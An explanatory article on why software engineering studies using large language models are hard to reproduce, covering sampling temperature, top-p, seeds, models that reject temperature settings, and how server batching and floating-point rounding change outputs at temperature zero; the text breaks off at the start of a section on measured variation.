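# Reproducibility of software engineering studies that use large language models

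## What it means to repeat a study that uses a language model

A study is reproducible, in the broad sense, if it can be done again with the same result. Software engineering researchers, who study how people build, test and maintain programs, have usually tried to make their studies reproducible by publishing their code and data with the paper. Many of their studies now also depend on a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and code and data alone may not be enough to reproduce the result. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) counted 78 publications with LLM experiments among the roughly 425 at one of the field's leading conferences in 2024. They managed to rerun five such studies and could not fully reproduce any of them.

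### Models, agents and benchmarks

An LLM is trained on large amounts of text and produces new text or code one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The text that a user or program sends to the model is called the prompt. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token it can produce, given the prompt and the output so far. The software then picks one token, appends it, and repeats the process. It usually picks at random, weighted by those probabilities, so one prompt can lead to many different answers. Lowering a setting called temperature makes the software choose the more probable tokens more often, while raising it spreads the choices more evenly.

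A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and researchers use it over the internet without ever having a copy. With an open-weight model, anyone who has the hardware can download the parameters (the numbers that training produced), store them and run the model for as long as they like.

A coding agent is a model that works on a programming task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. A program called a harness gives the model tools and instructions and controls when the agent stops. Anyone who tests an agent is therefore testing the harness and the model together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

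Most such tests are benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. SWE-bench, a widely used one, has 2,294 tasks from the code-hosting site GitHub, and SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 that people screened by hand. In each task the agent gets a program and a description of a problem with it, and its solution passes only if it fixes the failing tests without breaking the others. One attempt at one task is a trial, and one pass through all the tasks is a run. The usual score, pass@1, is the probability of solving a task in one attempt, averaged over the tasks. The research organisation Epoch AI judges that the harness affects scores on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model's own ability does. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may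 have been trained on the tasks or their solutions, and recommends a successor.

### Seven ways to use a model in a study

Benchmarking is only one way that studies use language models. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025) sorts studies into seven types by the role the model plays and offers eight guidelines for reporting them.

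In four kinds of study, the model is the researcher's instrument. As an annotator, it labels data. *Towards Evaluation Guidelines for Empirical Studies involving LLMs* (Wagner, Muñoz Barón and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of sorting commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to each change, into bug fixes, new features and restructuring. As a judge, it rates material against a standard. Lubos and colleagues asked Llama-2 whether written software requirements met a given quality criterion, and its answers agreed moderately with those of human experts on simple requirements and poorly on complex ones. In synthesis, the model draws themes out of many sources or makes artificial data, as when El-Hajjami and Salinesi generated artificial requirements for classification tasks. As a subject, it stands in for a human participant, for instance by answering as a user trying out a new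 interface. Baltes and colleagues see no compelling evidence that models simulate participants accurately.

The other three types of study look at models as tools for programmers. In usage studies, researchers observe people at work. Khojah and colleagues observed professional engineers using ChatGPT for a week and found that most used its output as a guide and wrote their own solutions. Other researchers build new tools on a model. TestPilot, by Schäfer and colleagues, writes tests for a function from its code and from usage examples in its documentation. The third type benchmarks models. RepairBench, for example, measures how often a model's first patch passes every test, using 574 faulty Java methods.

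The type of study determines what a repeat must reproduce. In a benchmark study, the model's output is the finding. In an annotation study, the output is used to reach a finding about something else, and a modest change in the labels can substantially alter that finding. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, show on three datasets that the choice of labeling method can flip the sign of an estimated effect. A usage study has a further difficulty, because the developers would differ even if the model were preserved perfectly.

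### Reproduction and replication

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. According to ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when "an independent group can obtain the same result using the author's own artifacts", and replicated when the group uses "artifacts which they develop completely independently". Artifacts are a study's digital objects, such as code, data, prompts and scripts. In both cases, ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020) requires results to agree within a tolerance acceptable for that kind of experiment, so the numbers need not be identical, but the differences must not change the paper's main claims.

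ACM swapped its definitions of "replicability" and "reproducibility" in 2020 to match usage outside computing, so a 2019 paper that follows ACM uses each word in the other's present sense. Usage still varies between fields. The political scientists Timoneda and Vallejo Vera use "replicability" to mean that the same data, code and model give the same results, and "reproducibility" to mean that the same model gives similar findings on new data.

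Repeating a study that used a hosted model doesn't fit ACM's definition of reproduction or replication well. Reproduction requires the same measuring system under the same operating conditions. A team can rerun the original scripts, prompts and tasks a year later on a model of the same name, but the model is the main part of the measuring system, and the company hosting it may have altered it or switched it off. The rerun isn't replication either, because the team developed nothing independently. Angermeir and colleagues call this a grey area and use the two words interchangeably, and Baltes and colleagues follow them.

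It is still useful to distinguish attempts that use the original authors' materials from those that don't, because having the materials makes a large practical difference. In what follows, a reproduction is another team's attempt to repeat a study with the authors' materials, even if the provider may have changed the model since. A replication is another team's attempt with its own materials. "Repeating" a study covers both.

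### Same text, same score, same conclusion

Anyone who repeats a study must also decide whether reproducing the result means getting the same text word for word, the same score within a margin stated in advance, or the same conclusion. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, proposed a similar scale for experiments in general, from identical outcomes through the same analysis to the same interpretation. He counts an experiment as reproduced once independent investigators draw the same conclusion, even if the raw output differs. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, applies the idea to LLMs and argues that calling a study "reproducible" is incomplete without naming the level and the test for it.

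Identical text is the hardest thing to get, but it matters when someone is tracing a software fault or auditing a particular answer. Verma lists what to hold fixed, including the model's exact revision, the graphics hardware, the versions of the supporting software and the other requests that the server processed at the same moment. Holding all of this fixed still does not guarantee identical text, and a user of a hosted model controls very little of it. *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* (2026) argues that identical output is a standard left over from older kinds of computing, and that researchers who insist on it give up the best models and the largest projects.

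A repeated run can also produce different text but nearly the same score. Verma ran three models on the same school mathematics questions, first with prefix caching on and then with it off. This server feature stores the computation for the shared opening of several prompts and reuses it. The text differed on 34 to 47% of the questions. Average accuracy moved by less than one percentage point, although between 1.1 and 2.0% of the questions went from a right answer to a wrong one and a similar share went the other way. That would be close enough for someone who wanted to reproduce the average score, but perhaps not for someone who cared about particular questions.

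The margin needs a basis, and it needs to be stated beforehand, since otherwise almost any gap can pass as close enough. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera point out that the score from one run is a single draw from a spread of possible scores, and propose that a replication succeeds when it recovers the same distribution of results. That seems the right standard for sampled output, but it requires the original authors to have run their study several times. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera also acknowledge that a measure can be perfectly stable and still be wrong every time.

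A repeated study often reaches the original conclusion even when its numbers differ. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 re-estimated effects from published studies. Its estimate fell within a strict margin of the original in 24% of them and within a margin four times as wide in 50%, but its conclusion matched in 80%. How well a conclusion holds up depends a good deal on what it claims. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (Sarkar, 2026) ranked eight models by how consistently they extracted the structure of a prompt, then recomputed the ranking many times on resampled sets of prompts. The model in last place stayed there in 99% of the resamples, so the finding that it was the worst was safe. It was not safe to call the top model the best, because it kept first place in only 68%. The four in the middle kept their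 places in 27 to 48%.

### One imaginary study, from prompt to published number

Suppose a team runs a coding agent once on 500 bug-fixing tasks, using one hosted model. The agent passes 310 tasks, so the paper reports a score of 62.0% and says the agent beats an older tool that scored 61.2%. A year later, another team does its own run with the original materials and gets 302 passes, or 60.4%. Hardly any of the generated text matches the first run's, but the score is within two points. The agent still fixes most of the bugs, but it now scores below the older tool. The second run could have departed from the original at any of the following points.

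When a second team repeats a study, its harness sends prompts to a model identified by name. The name may be a snapshot, which is a dated identifier for a fixed version, such as gpt-4o-2024-05-13, or an alias, such as gpt-4o, which the provider can point to a newer model. If the original study used an alias, the second team may be testing a different model without knowing it. OpenAI promises that its dated versions stay stable, but Angermeir and colleagues note that nobody has shown how far the promise holds. The model may also no longer be available. Four of the eight models that Sarkar tested were withdrawn within ten weeks.

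The server then computes the probabilities for the next token. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding the same values in a different order can give a slightly different total. Two identical requests may therefore produce slightly different probabilities. When two tokens are nearly tied, this difference can change which one is more probable.

The software then draws the next token at random according to the model's probabilities. At some point in a fix, for example, the model might give "if" a probability of 0.55 and "return" 0.40. One run could draw "if" and another "return". Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the two runs may produce different programs.

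The agent acts on what it writes, and the results depend on its environment. In a repeated study, it may run a test on a slower machine, or install a supporting package that has since changed, and receive an error message that the first agent never saw. That message goes into the next prompt, so even a model that always gave the same answer to the same prompt would act differently from then on.

Some trials never finish, because a connection drops or the test machine runs out of memory. Suppose this happened in 12 of the 190 trials that didn't pass in the original study. Counting them as failures gives a score of 62.0%. Leaving them out gives 310 of 488, or 63.5%. Running them again could give anything from 62.0% to 64.4%. This choice can change the score by more than the agent's lead over the older tool, and if the paper doesn't report it, the second team has to guess.

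The same goes for everything else that a paper leaves out. Changes in prompt formatting alone have shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, according to work that Baltes and colleagues cite. In another of Verma's experiments, only the cap on answer length changed between runs of one model on mathematics questions. The model got 0.08% of them right with a cap of 8 tokens and 93.18% with a cap of 1,024. Such omissions are common. *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a review of 640 papers, found persistent problems with running the published code, recording versions and access.

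The most useful thing to publish may be the model's responses. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026) is based on 320 requests to two dated model versions, and its materials include every response. Sending the same requests again will not reproduce those responses exactly, but every later step is deterministic, so another team that starts from the saved responses in the same software environment will get the published numbers.

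## How temperature changes a model's output, and what lowering it achieves

For years, researchers set an LLM's temperature to 0 to make its answers repeatable. This removes the random choice of the next token, and many published software engineering protocols depend on it. It works less well than commonly believed, and many of the newest hosted models no longer accept the setting.

### From scores to probabilities

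At each step, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. The version in *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) is the usual one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and pᵢ is the probability that the software picks that token. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add up to 1.

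If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.5, the exponentials at T = 1 are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.65. These add up to 11.76, so the top token has a probability of 7.39 / 11.76, or 0.63. At T = 0.5, dividing the scores by T doubles them to 4, 2 and 1, and the same calculation gives the top token a probability of 0.84.

| Temperature | Token with score 2.0 | Token with score 1.0 | Token with score 0.5 |
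|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.0005 |

Temperature changes the odds between tokens but not their ranking. Halving the temperature squares those odds. If the top token is about 2.7 times as likely as the runner-up at T = 1, it is 7.4 times as likely at T = 0.5 and 148 times as likely at T = 0.2.

Even when the top choice has a probability of 0.993 at each step, the software is likely to choose a different token at least once in a long program. If every step of a 200-token answer had the probabilities in the bottom row, the software would take the top choice throughout only about 23% of the time (0.99276, the unrounded figure, to the power of 200). A single different token can lead to a different program.

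Many tokens in a program are almost forced, such as a closing bracket, while a few decide what the program does. Near-ties in probability at those few tokens matter most for reproducibility. Suppose a model gives "if" a probability of 0.55 and "return" 0.40. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.2 raises the probability of "if" only to 0.83. In a 200-token program with ten such choices, the software would take the top option at all ten only about 16% of the time, even if the other 190 tokens were certain.

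At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software instead takes the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. It picks each token without considering what could follow, so the finished text may not be the most probable text. For example, the model might give "if" a probability of 0.55 and "return" a probability of 0.4. If the likeliest continuation of "if" has a probability of 0.5, that pair has a probability of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. If "return" has a continuation with a probability of 0.9, that pair has a higher probability, 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, but greedy decoding has already chosen "if".

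### Top-p, top-k and the seed

Two other settings limit which tokens the software may draw. Top-k keeps only the k most probable tokens. Top-p keeps the smallest group of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example at T = 1, a top-p of 0.8 keeps two tokens, because the first has a probability of only 0.63 and the first two add up to 0.86. The software then rescales their probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27 so that they add up to 1. A top-p of 0.5 would keep only the first token, which has the same effect as greedy decoding.

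Temperature and top-p interact. Software commonly applies the temperature first. In this example, a temperature of 0.5 then raises the top token's probability to 0.84, and a top-p of 0.8 removes every other token. Together the two settings make the choice greedy, which neither does alone. A paper that reports the temperature but not top-p therefore doesn't fully specify how its model chose tokens.

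A seed fixes the random numbers used in sampling without changing the probabilities. The software picks each token by drawing a number between 0 and 1 and checking which token's range it falls in. In the example at T = 1, a draw below 0.63 selects the top token, and a draw between 0.63 and 0.86 selects the runner-up. The same seed produces the same sequence of draws, so if the probabilities are also the same, the whole text is the same. This lets a researcher sample at an ordinary temperature and still replay a run, or do ten runs with ten seeds and replay any of them.

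A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same output if the model's probabilities change slightly between runs. Suppose the software picks the top token when the random draw is below 0.6285, and the draw is 0.6284. If the server computes that boundary as 0.6283 on the next run, the same draw gives the runner-up. OpenAI accordingly described its seed setting as giving only mostly consistent output. A seed is much more dependable on an open-weight model that researchers run themselves, though the hardware and software must still be the same.

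### ChatGPT at temperature 0

*An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation* (Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) contains the best-known measurements of what temperature 0 achieves in programming. The measurements are of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now several generations old, so the figures are best treated as historical.

Ouyang and colleagues took 829 programming problems from three benchmarks: 165 competition problems from CodeContests, 500 problems from APPS, which mixes introductory, interview and competition problems, and all 164 short, hand-written problems in HumanEval. They sent each problem to the model five times with the same prompt and compared the five Python programs in three ways. They ran the benchmark's tests and checked whether the programs' outputs matched, counting identical error messages as a match. They also compared the programs' text,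 and their structure using syntax trees, which represent how the parts of a program fit together.

At the default temperature of 1, the five programs often behaved differently. On 76% of the CodeContests problems, 51% of the APPS problems and 48% of the HumanEval problems, no test produced the same output from all five. On 40% of the HumanEval problems, one program passed every test while another passed none. Setting the temperature to 0 greatly reduced the share of problems with no agreement, to 44%, 27% and 18% respectively, but the outputs were still far from identical.

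For CodeContests, Ouyang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 0.5:

| CodeContests, five requests per problem | T = 0 | T = 0.5 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of tests passed | 15% | 16% | 16% |
| Average gap between best and worst program, in points | 11 | 15 | 24 |
| Problems with no test on which all five agreed | 44% | 62% | 76% |
| Average text overlap with the first program (1 = identical) | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

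The share with no agreement is a strict measure, because one differing program out of five is enough to prevent agreement on every test. Compared in pairs, the programs gave the same output on 59% of tests at temperature 0 and 27% at temperature 1. CodeContests was also very hard for GPT-3.5, so much of this variation is among wrong programs. The top row of the table matters most for studies that report averages. Temperature had almost no effect on the programs' average quality but a large effect on how much they varied.

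Another of their experiments suggests that the remaining variation came from the server. An API request can ask for several answers at once. At temperature 0, five answers from one request had identical text, while five answers from separate requests had an average overlap of only 0.61. Greedy decoding therefore worked as expected within a request, but something changed between requests.

Asking the model to reason step by step led to more variation at temperature 0, and asking for concise code led to less. Ouyang and colleagues also reviewed 76 papers on code generation with LLMs and found that only 21% accounted for this kind of variation.

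Liu, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *No Need to Lift a Finger Anymore?*, tested a process with more steps. They gave ChatGPT 728 problems from the practice site LeetCode, in five programming languages. When a program failed, they sent the error back in the same conversation, for up to five rounds of fixes. They used ChatGPT's default temperature of 0.7 to match real use. Repeated runs produced programs that differed in correctness, complexity and security, and the fixing varied at temperature 0 as well as at 0.7. Small differences can build up over the rounds, as they do in an agent's run, because each error message goes into the next prompt.

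### Does low temperature produce better code?

Ouyang and colleagues concluded that a low temperature might be the better choice for generating code, because it reduced variation without reducing quality. In *Studying How Configurations Impact Code Generation in LLMs*, however, Donato, Mariani and colleagues (2025) advise against temperature 0 for code generation. They asked GPT-4o to write 548 Java methods that programmers had added to GitHub projects after the model's training data ended. They made 27,400 requests in all, and counted a method as solved if it compiled and passed the project's tests.

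The two studies agree more in their measurements than in their advice. Donato and colleagues also found that temperature hardly affected the average request, with a success rate of 36.4% at temperature 0 and 37.7% at temperature 2. But they also made ten requests for each method at each temperature and counted how many methods the model solved at least once. The model solved the most at temperatures 1.2 and 2, while the extra attempts helped little at temperature 0. On one short method, which checks whether the rows of a matrix have different lengths, the model failed all ten times at temperature 0, making much the same mistakes each time, but sometimes succeeded at 1.2 and 2.

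One model might solve the same 36 methods out of 100 every time, while another solves each of 72 methods on half its attempts. Both solve 36% on average in a single attempt, so a study that reports only pass@1 would not show the difference. After ten attempts, the first model has still solved 36 methods, and the second has solved nearly all 72. Which is better depends on whether the user will try more than once and can recognise a correct answer, for instance by running tests.

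Donato and colleagues also report that top-p matters much more than temperature. With the temperature at 1.2, the success rate rose from 37.6% at a top-p of 0.95 to 49.3% at a top-p of 0. Setting either top-p or temperature to 0 should leave only the most probable token, so the two configurations should give nearly the same result. But their success rates differed by 13 points, and the paper does not explain why. The service may have handled a top-p of 0 differently from its description, or something else may have changed between the two batches of requests. Until somebody repeats this, I would treat the 49.3% as unexplained and not as a reason to adopt the setting.

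Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, measured how temperature affects a model's success rate on individual questions. They ran four open-weight models on programming, mathematics and reasoning questions, typically drawing 1,500 answers per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Nearly every question followed one of two patterns. In the first, the success rate approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0, and falls as the temperature rises. In the second, greedy decoding fails, and the success rate climbs to a peak at some higher temperature, then falls. At exactly 0, with server effects removed, the model either always solves a given question or never does.

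Many questions with the second pattern were easy. Accuracy on them peaked at a high level just above temperature 0, so a slight increase in temperature was enough for the model to avoid its wrong greedy answer. A benchmark run at temperature 0 scores such a question as a failure, and repeating the run won't show that the model can answer it.

The best temperature also depends on the number of attempts. Orly and colleagues define a question's hardness as roughly the number of attempts that gives a 63% chance of solving it at least once. With ten attempts, a model solves questions of hardness one at almost any temperature and almost never solves questions of hardness one thousand, so the choice of temperature mostly matters for questions in between. No fixed temperature was best for every number of attempts, and each fell about 10% short of the best possible mix of temperatures at some number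 of attempts. A temperature that suits a study of single attempts may therefore be a poor choice for a study that allows a hundred.

*Empowering AI to Generate Better AI Code* (2025) describes a tool that writes deep-learning projects. The tool scored best at a temperature of 1.5, while competing methods often use 0, but the score was CodeBLEU, which measures resemblance to a reference solution and not whether the code works. *Token Signatures of Code* (2026) tested whether the temperature used, between 0.3 and 1, could be detected in 352,000 programs written by a Grok model and a Claude model. For Grok, accuracy in telling two temperatures apart was about 50%, no better than guessing. For Claude, accuracy rose as the temperatures moved apart but stayed below 65%. Temperature thus had little effect on coding style, though two samples can share a style and still differ in which programs work.

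### When a low temperature is worth using

A low temperature makes a single run less noisy, which helps when a researcher is debugging a script or can afford only one run. It also suits data labeling, where the researcher wants one answer per item.

Lowering the temperature helps less than it seems to when comparing two tools. Greedy decoding removes the random draw, but a reworded prompt can still flip a near-tie between two tokens and change the rest of the output. If prompt A beats prompt B by two points at temperature 0, the gap may be due more to a few near-ties than to the quality of the prompts. Ten runs at temperature 0 would give almost the same gap each time, making it look reliable. Repeated sampling at an ordinary temperature shows how large a gap chance alone can produce.

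A score at temperature 0 also describes a setting that few users of a chat product encounter. Liu and colleagues chose 0.7 because people used ChatGPT that way. Greedy decoding can also get stuck in loops, because a phrase the model has just written may become the most likely continuation. For a claim about how well a model programs, the better default is therefore the setting people use, with several runs. Temperature 0 is defensible where the study needs one stable answer, as long as the paper does not present that stability as accuracy.

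### Models that no longer take a temperature

Researchers can no longer choose the temperature on many current models. Anthropic dropped temperature, top-p and top-k with Claude Opus 4.7, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers' models. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out all three and warns that some values return an error. According to LiteLLM, a program that translates requests between providers' formats, the earlier Fable 5.1 returns an error for any temperature or top-p other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) report such errors for the small model Haiku 5.5 too, which was released in October 2026. The same notes mention requests that set a temperature on the older Sonnet 4.6, so that model evidently still accepts one.

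OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering, return an error at most reasoning-effort settings if a request sets the temperature. *Options and Reasoning Effort*, part of the documentation for the Nette programming framework, says these errors began with GPT-5.1, and that Google's Gemini, and DeepSeek when it is reasoning, accept a temperature but ignore it. Those statements come from a third party, and the rules change with each release, so a team should check the provider's page for its exact model.

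An ignored temperature setting is worse for research than an error, because an error stops the script and alerts the researcher. If the setting is ignored, the script finishes, and the paper reports temperature 0 in good faith although the software sampled every token. Whether a setting is rejected or ignored can depend on the service used to reach the model. OpenRouter, for example, drops a temperature sent to Claude Sonnet 5 and lets the request succeed. Researchers can check for this by sending an open-ended prompt, such as a request for a random city, twenty times at temperature 0 and twenty times without the setting. If the answers vary equally in both batches, the setting probably has no effect.

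### What a study can still set

The main control left on these models is reasoning effort, which sets how much the model reasons before it answers. Claude Fable 5.2 has five levels, from low to max, and uses high by default. Setting the effort level is not a substitute for lowering the temperature, because the software still samples the tokens, so two requests at the same level can give different programs.

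Effort also needs care when a study compares models or moves to a new one. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a default effort of medium, whereas Opus 5 defaulted to high. A team that updates the model name and leaves effort unset therefore changes both the model and the effort level. Even with both set to high, the models aren't equivalent, because Opus 5.5 tends to reason more than Opus 5 at the same level, especially at the top two levels. A fairer comparison runs each model at several levels and reports the tokens used alongside the scores.

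An intermediary can discard the reasoning effort setting, as it can with temperature. Until June 22, 2026, OpenRouter ignored its reasoning effort parameter on Claude 4.6 and newer models. Anyone who used that parameter before then to compare low with high effort on these models was probably comparing the default with itself, unless they had also set the level through the separate verbosity option.

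Suppose a script from 2024 sets temperature to 0, caps the answer at 256 tokens, and starts the model's reply with an opening bracket to get structured data. On Claude Fable 5.2, the temperature setting can trigger an error, and the pre-written bracket does trigger one. Even with both removed, the script may fail because reasoning counts towards the cap and can use up all 256 tokens before the answer begins. Telling the model in the prompt to answer without deliberating will not help, since Anthropic found that Fable 5.2 still reasons at medium effort and above. The researcher has to raise the cap, request structured output another way, and choose an effort level, a setting the original study did not have.

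Each of these changes is reasonable, but together they make a new protocol, so the paper should list them. It should describe the temperature as "not settable" rather than 0. The original score measured which tasks the model's greedy answer solved, whereas the new score estimates how often a sampled answer succeeds, and one run gives only one draw of it. On the older models the two averages were within about a point of each other, but the greedy answer can fail on a task that sampled answers nearly always solve.

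Researchers can still set the temperature, top-p, top-k and seed by running open-weight models themselves. Orly and colleagues could test temperatures as high as 4.2 because they used such models. But this approach excludes the strongest hosted models, which are often the ones a study is about.

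## Why the same request can give different answers at temperature zero

Ouyang and colleagues found differences between separate requests at temperature 0, which suggests that a model's token scores change slightly from one request to the next. The main reason is that a server handles many users' requests at once, and the number of requests affects how it rounds its arithmetic.

### Why the order of addition matters

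Computers keep only a fixed number of significant digits when they store a number, a format known as floating point. In September 2025, Horace He and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab explained what this does to language models in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. With three digits, for example, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because there is no room for the rest of 1,253.4. Each addition can lose something in this way, and the loss depends on the order:

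(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0

0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line, 0.1 is too small to change 10²⁰, so it is lost before the subtraction. In the second, the two large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. Few real calculations have errors this large, but He also added the same eight numbers in thousands of random orders and got 102 different totals, all extremely close to the correct answer of zero.

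A model calculates a token's score through many layers, each with long sums. Adding the same terms in a different order gives slightly different scores.

### How other people's requests change the arithmetic

Models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations in parallel. One request rarely uses a GPU's full capacity, so the server groups requests into a batch and computes the next token for each of them at the same time. Requests join the batch as they arrive and leave as they finish, so its size changes with the load.

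Kernels, the programs that do the arithmetic on the GPU, divide up the work in whatever way is fastest for the current batch. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that adds four numbers, a, b, c and d, for each request on a GPU with two processing units. If the batch holds one request, the kernel splits the sum between the units, so one computes a + b, the other computes c + d, and the kernel adds the results. If the batch holds four requests, there is enough work to give each unit whole requests, so a single unit adds a, b, c and d in sequence. The two orders of addition round differently, so the last digits of the total may differ.

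Horace He argues that parallel hardware alone doesn't explain the differences, although a popular explanation blames it and leaves out the batch. In that explanation, the GPU's processing units finish in an unpredictable order, so the GPU also adds the partial sums in an unpredictable order. He accepts that some GPU operations work this way, but points out that a model doesn't need any of them to produce text. He ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got bitwise identical results.

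A server that received the same requests in the same batches would therefore give the same answers. Users see variation because each controls only one of the requests. He adds that servers built on other kinds of chip have the same problem. The distinction matters because engineers can write kernels that always add in the same order, but they cannot control which processing unit finishes first.

### From a rounding error to a different program

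A slightly different score changes the text only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows one such case, in which two greedy answers to the same question were identical up to a certain word. For that word, one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. The other gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so greedy decoding chose "have". The probability of "know" moved by about three percentage points, far more than the rounding error in any single addition, because errors build up across the model's layers.

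After two runs first produce different tokens, each run generates the rest of its answer from different text. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly answers then diverge in *LLM-42*. They sent 350 chat requests to the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct one at a time, then again at six per second so that the server batched them. The paired answers typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. Most pairs that differed at one token differed again almost immediately.

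Long answers are thus much more likely to vary between runs than short ones. If, for illustration, rounding changed one token in 2,000, a 512-token answer would have a 23% chance of at least one change, and a 10,000-token answer would have a chance of over 99%. Models that reason at length before answering often write thousands of tokens, so their text will seldom repeat exactly on a busy server.

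### One prompt sent a thousand times

Horace He tested the batching explanation on Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model. The model answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, writing 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 distinct answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, in a sentence about Feynman's birthplace, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". That split alone would have produced only two distinct answers, so nearly all the variety came from later ties.

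He then replaced the standard kernels with batch-invariant ones, which add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. This is strong evidence for the batching explanation, because changing only the order of arithmetic removed all the variation. The figure of 80 is less informative because it comes from one prompt and one model, and it would probably have been different under another server load.

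The batch-invariant fix made the server slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on one GPU, the standard software took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 requests. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a version with a better kernel for one operation took 42 seconds.

### Number formats and hardware

The size of each rounding error depends on how many digits the computer keeps. Most models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps 7 binary digits after the leading one. Another 16-bit format, FP16, keeps 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 keeps 23.

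Yuan and colleagues measured this effect by running four small open-weight models with greedy decoding on mathematics and programming benchmarks. They used 12 setups that combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across these setups, in percentage points, on LiveCodeBench's easy programming problems.

| Model | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
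|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 1.67 | 1.28 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 2.31 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.79 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.25 |

The first two models reason at length, and their BF16 scores varied by around two points when only the machine setup changed. Many papers report improvements of that size. On AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, the first model's standard deviation reached 9.15 points in BF16 and was zero in FP32. The benchmark has only 30 problems, though, so each answer is worth more than three points.

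The text varied more than the scores. On 500 mathematics problems, the first model's answers differed between at least two of the 12 setups for over 90% of the problems in BF16, but for only 2.2% in FP32. The order of addition still changes at higher precision, but the resulting errors are so small that they seldom change which of two nearly tied tokens the model chooses.

Different GPUs can round differently even with the same batch. Yuan and colleagues found that token probabilities usually varied more with four GPUs than with two, and slightly more on one type of GPU than on the other. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared several GPU types, including one from Huawei, and found that probabilities near 0 or 1 hardly varied, but those between 0.2 and 0.8 varied significantly. Hardware is therefore a well-supported reason why two laboratories get different text from the same open-weight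 model. It could also explain variation in a hosted model if the provider spreads requests over different machines, but users cannot see whether it does.

### Caching, expert routing and speculative decoding

There is good evidence that prefix caching, the reuse of stored calculations for the opening of a prompt, can change a model's answers. In Verma's test, switching it on or off changed the text of many answers. At each token, the model sums over all the earlier tokens, and the software may group that sum differently depending on which tokens came from the cache. This can easily affect a repeated experiment, because a script that sends the same prompt ten times may compute the whole prompt the first time and reuse the stored part the other nine.

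Mixture-of-experts routing is a less certain cause. Such a model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. In the usual design, each token goes to the experts that suit it best. In another design, which *Stealing User Prompts from Mixture of Experts* (2024) examines, each expert takes a fixed number of tokens from the entire batch. One user's tokens can then displace another's from an expert, so the content of other people's requests can affect the answer even with better rounding.

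That mechanism is real, but there is little evidence that it explains most of the differences researchers see. The Qwen model that gave He 1,000 identical answers is itself a mixture-of-experts model. *Batch Invariance*, from the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving open-weight models, lists several such models, including DeepSeek-V3, among those they have verified. Routing could still matter for a hosted model that uses the second design, but providers seldom publish such details.

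Speculative decoding speeds up a server by having a small model propose several tokens, which the large model then checks together. With greedy decoding, the large model should accept only tokens it would have chosen itself, so in exact arithmetic the output would not change. But checking several tokens at once gives the kernels a different amount of work from generating them one at a time, which can change the rounding. Batching can affect rounding in the same way. Few direct measurements exist for speculative decoding, so the effect there is plausible but not established.

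### How much answers vary in practice

Several teams have measured variation at temperature 0, and it is common enough that Messina and Scotta (2026) proposed a name for it in *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models*.

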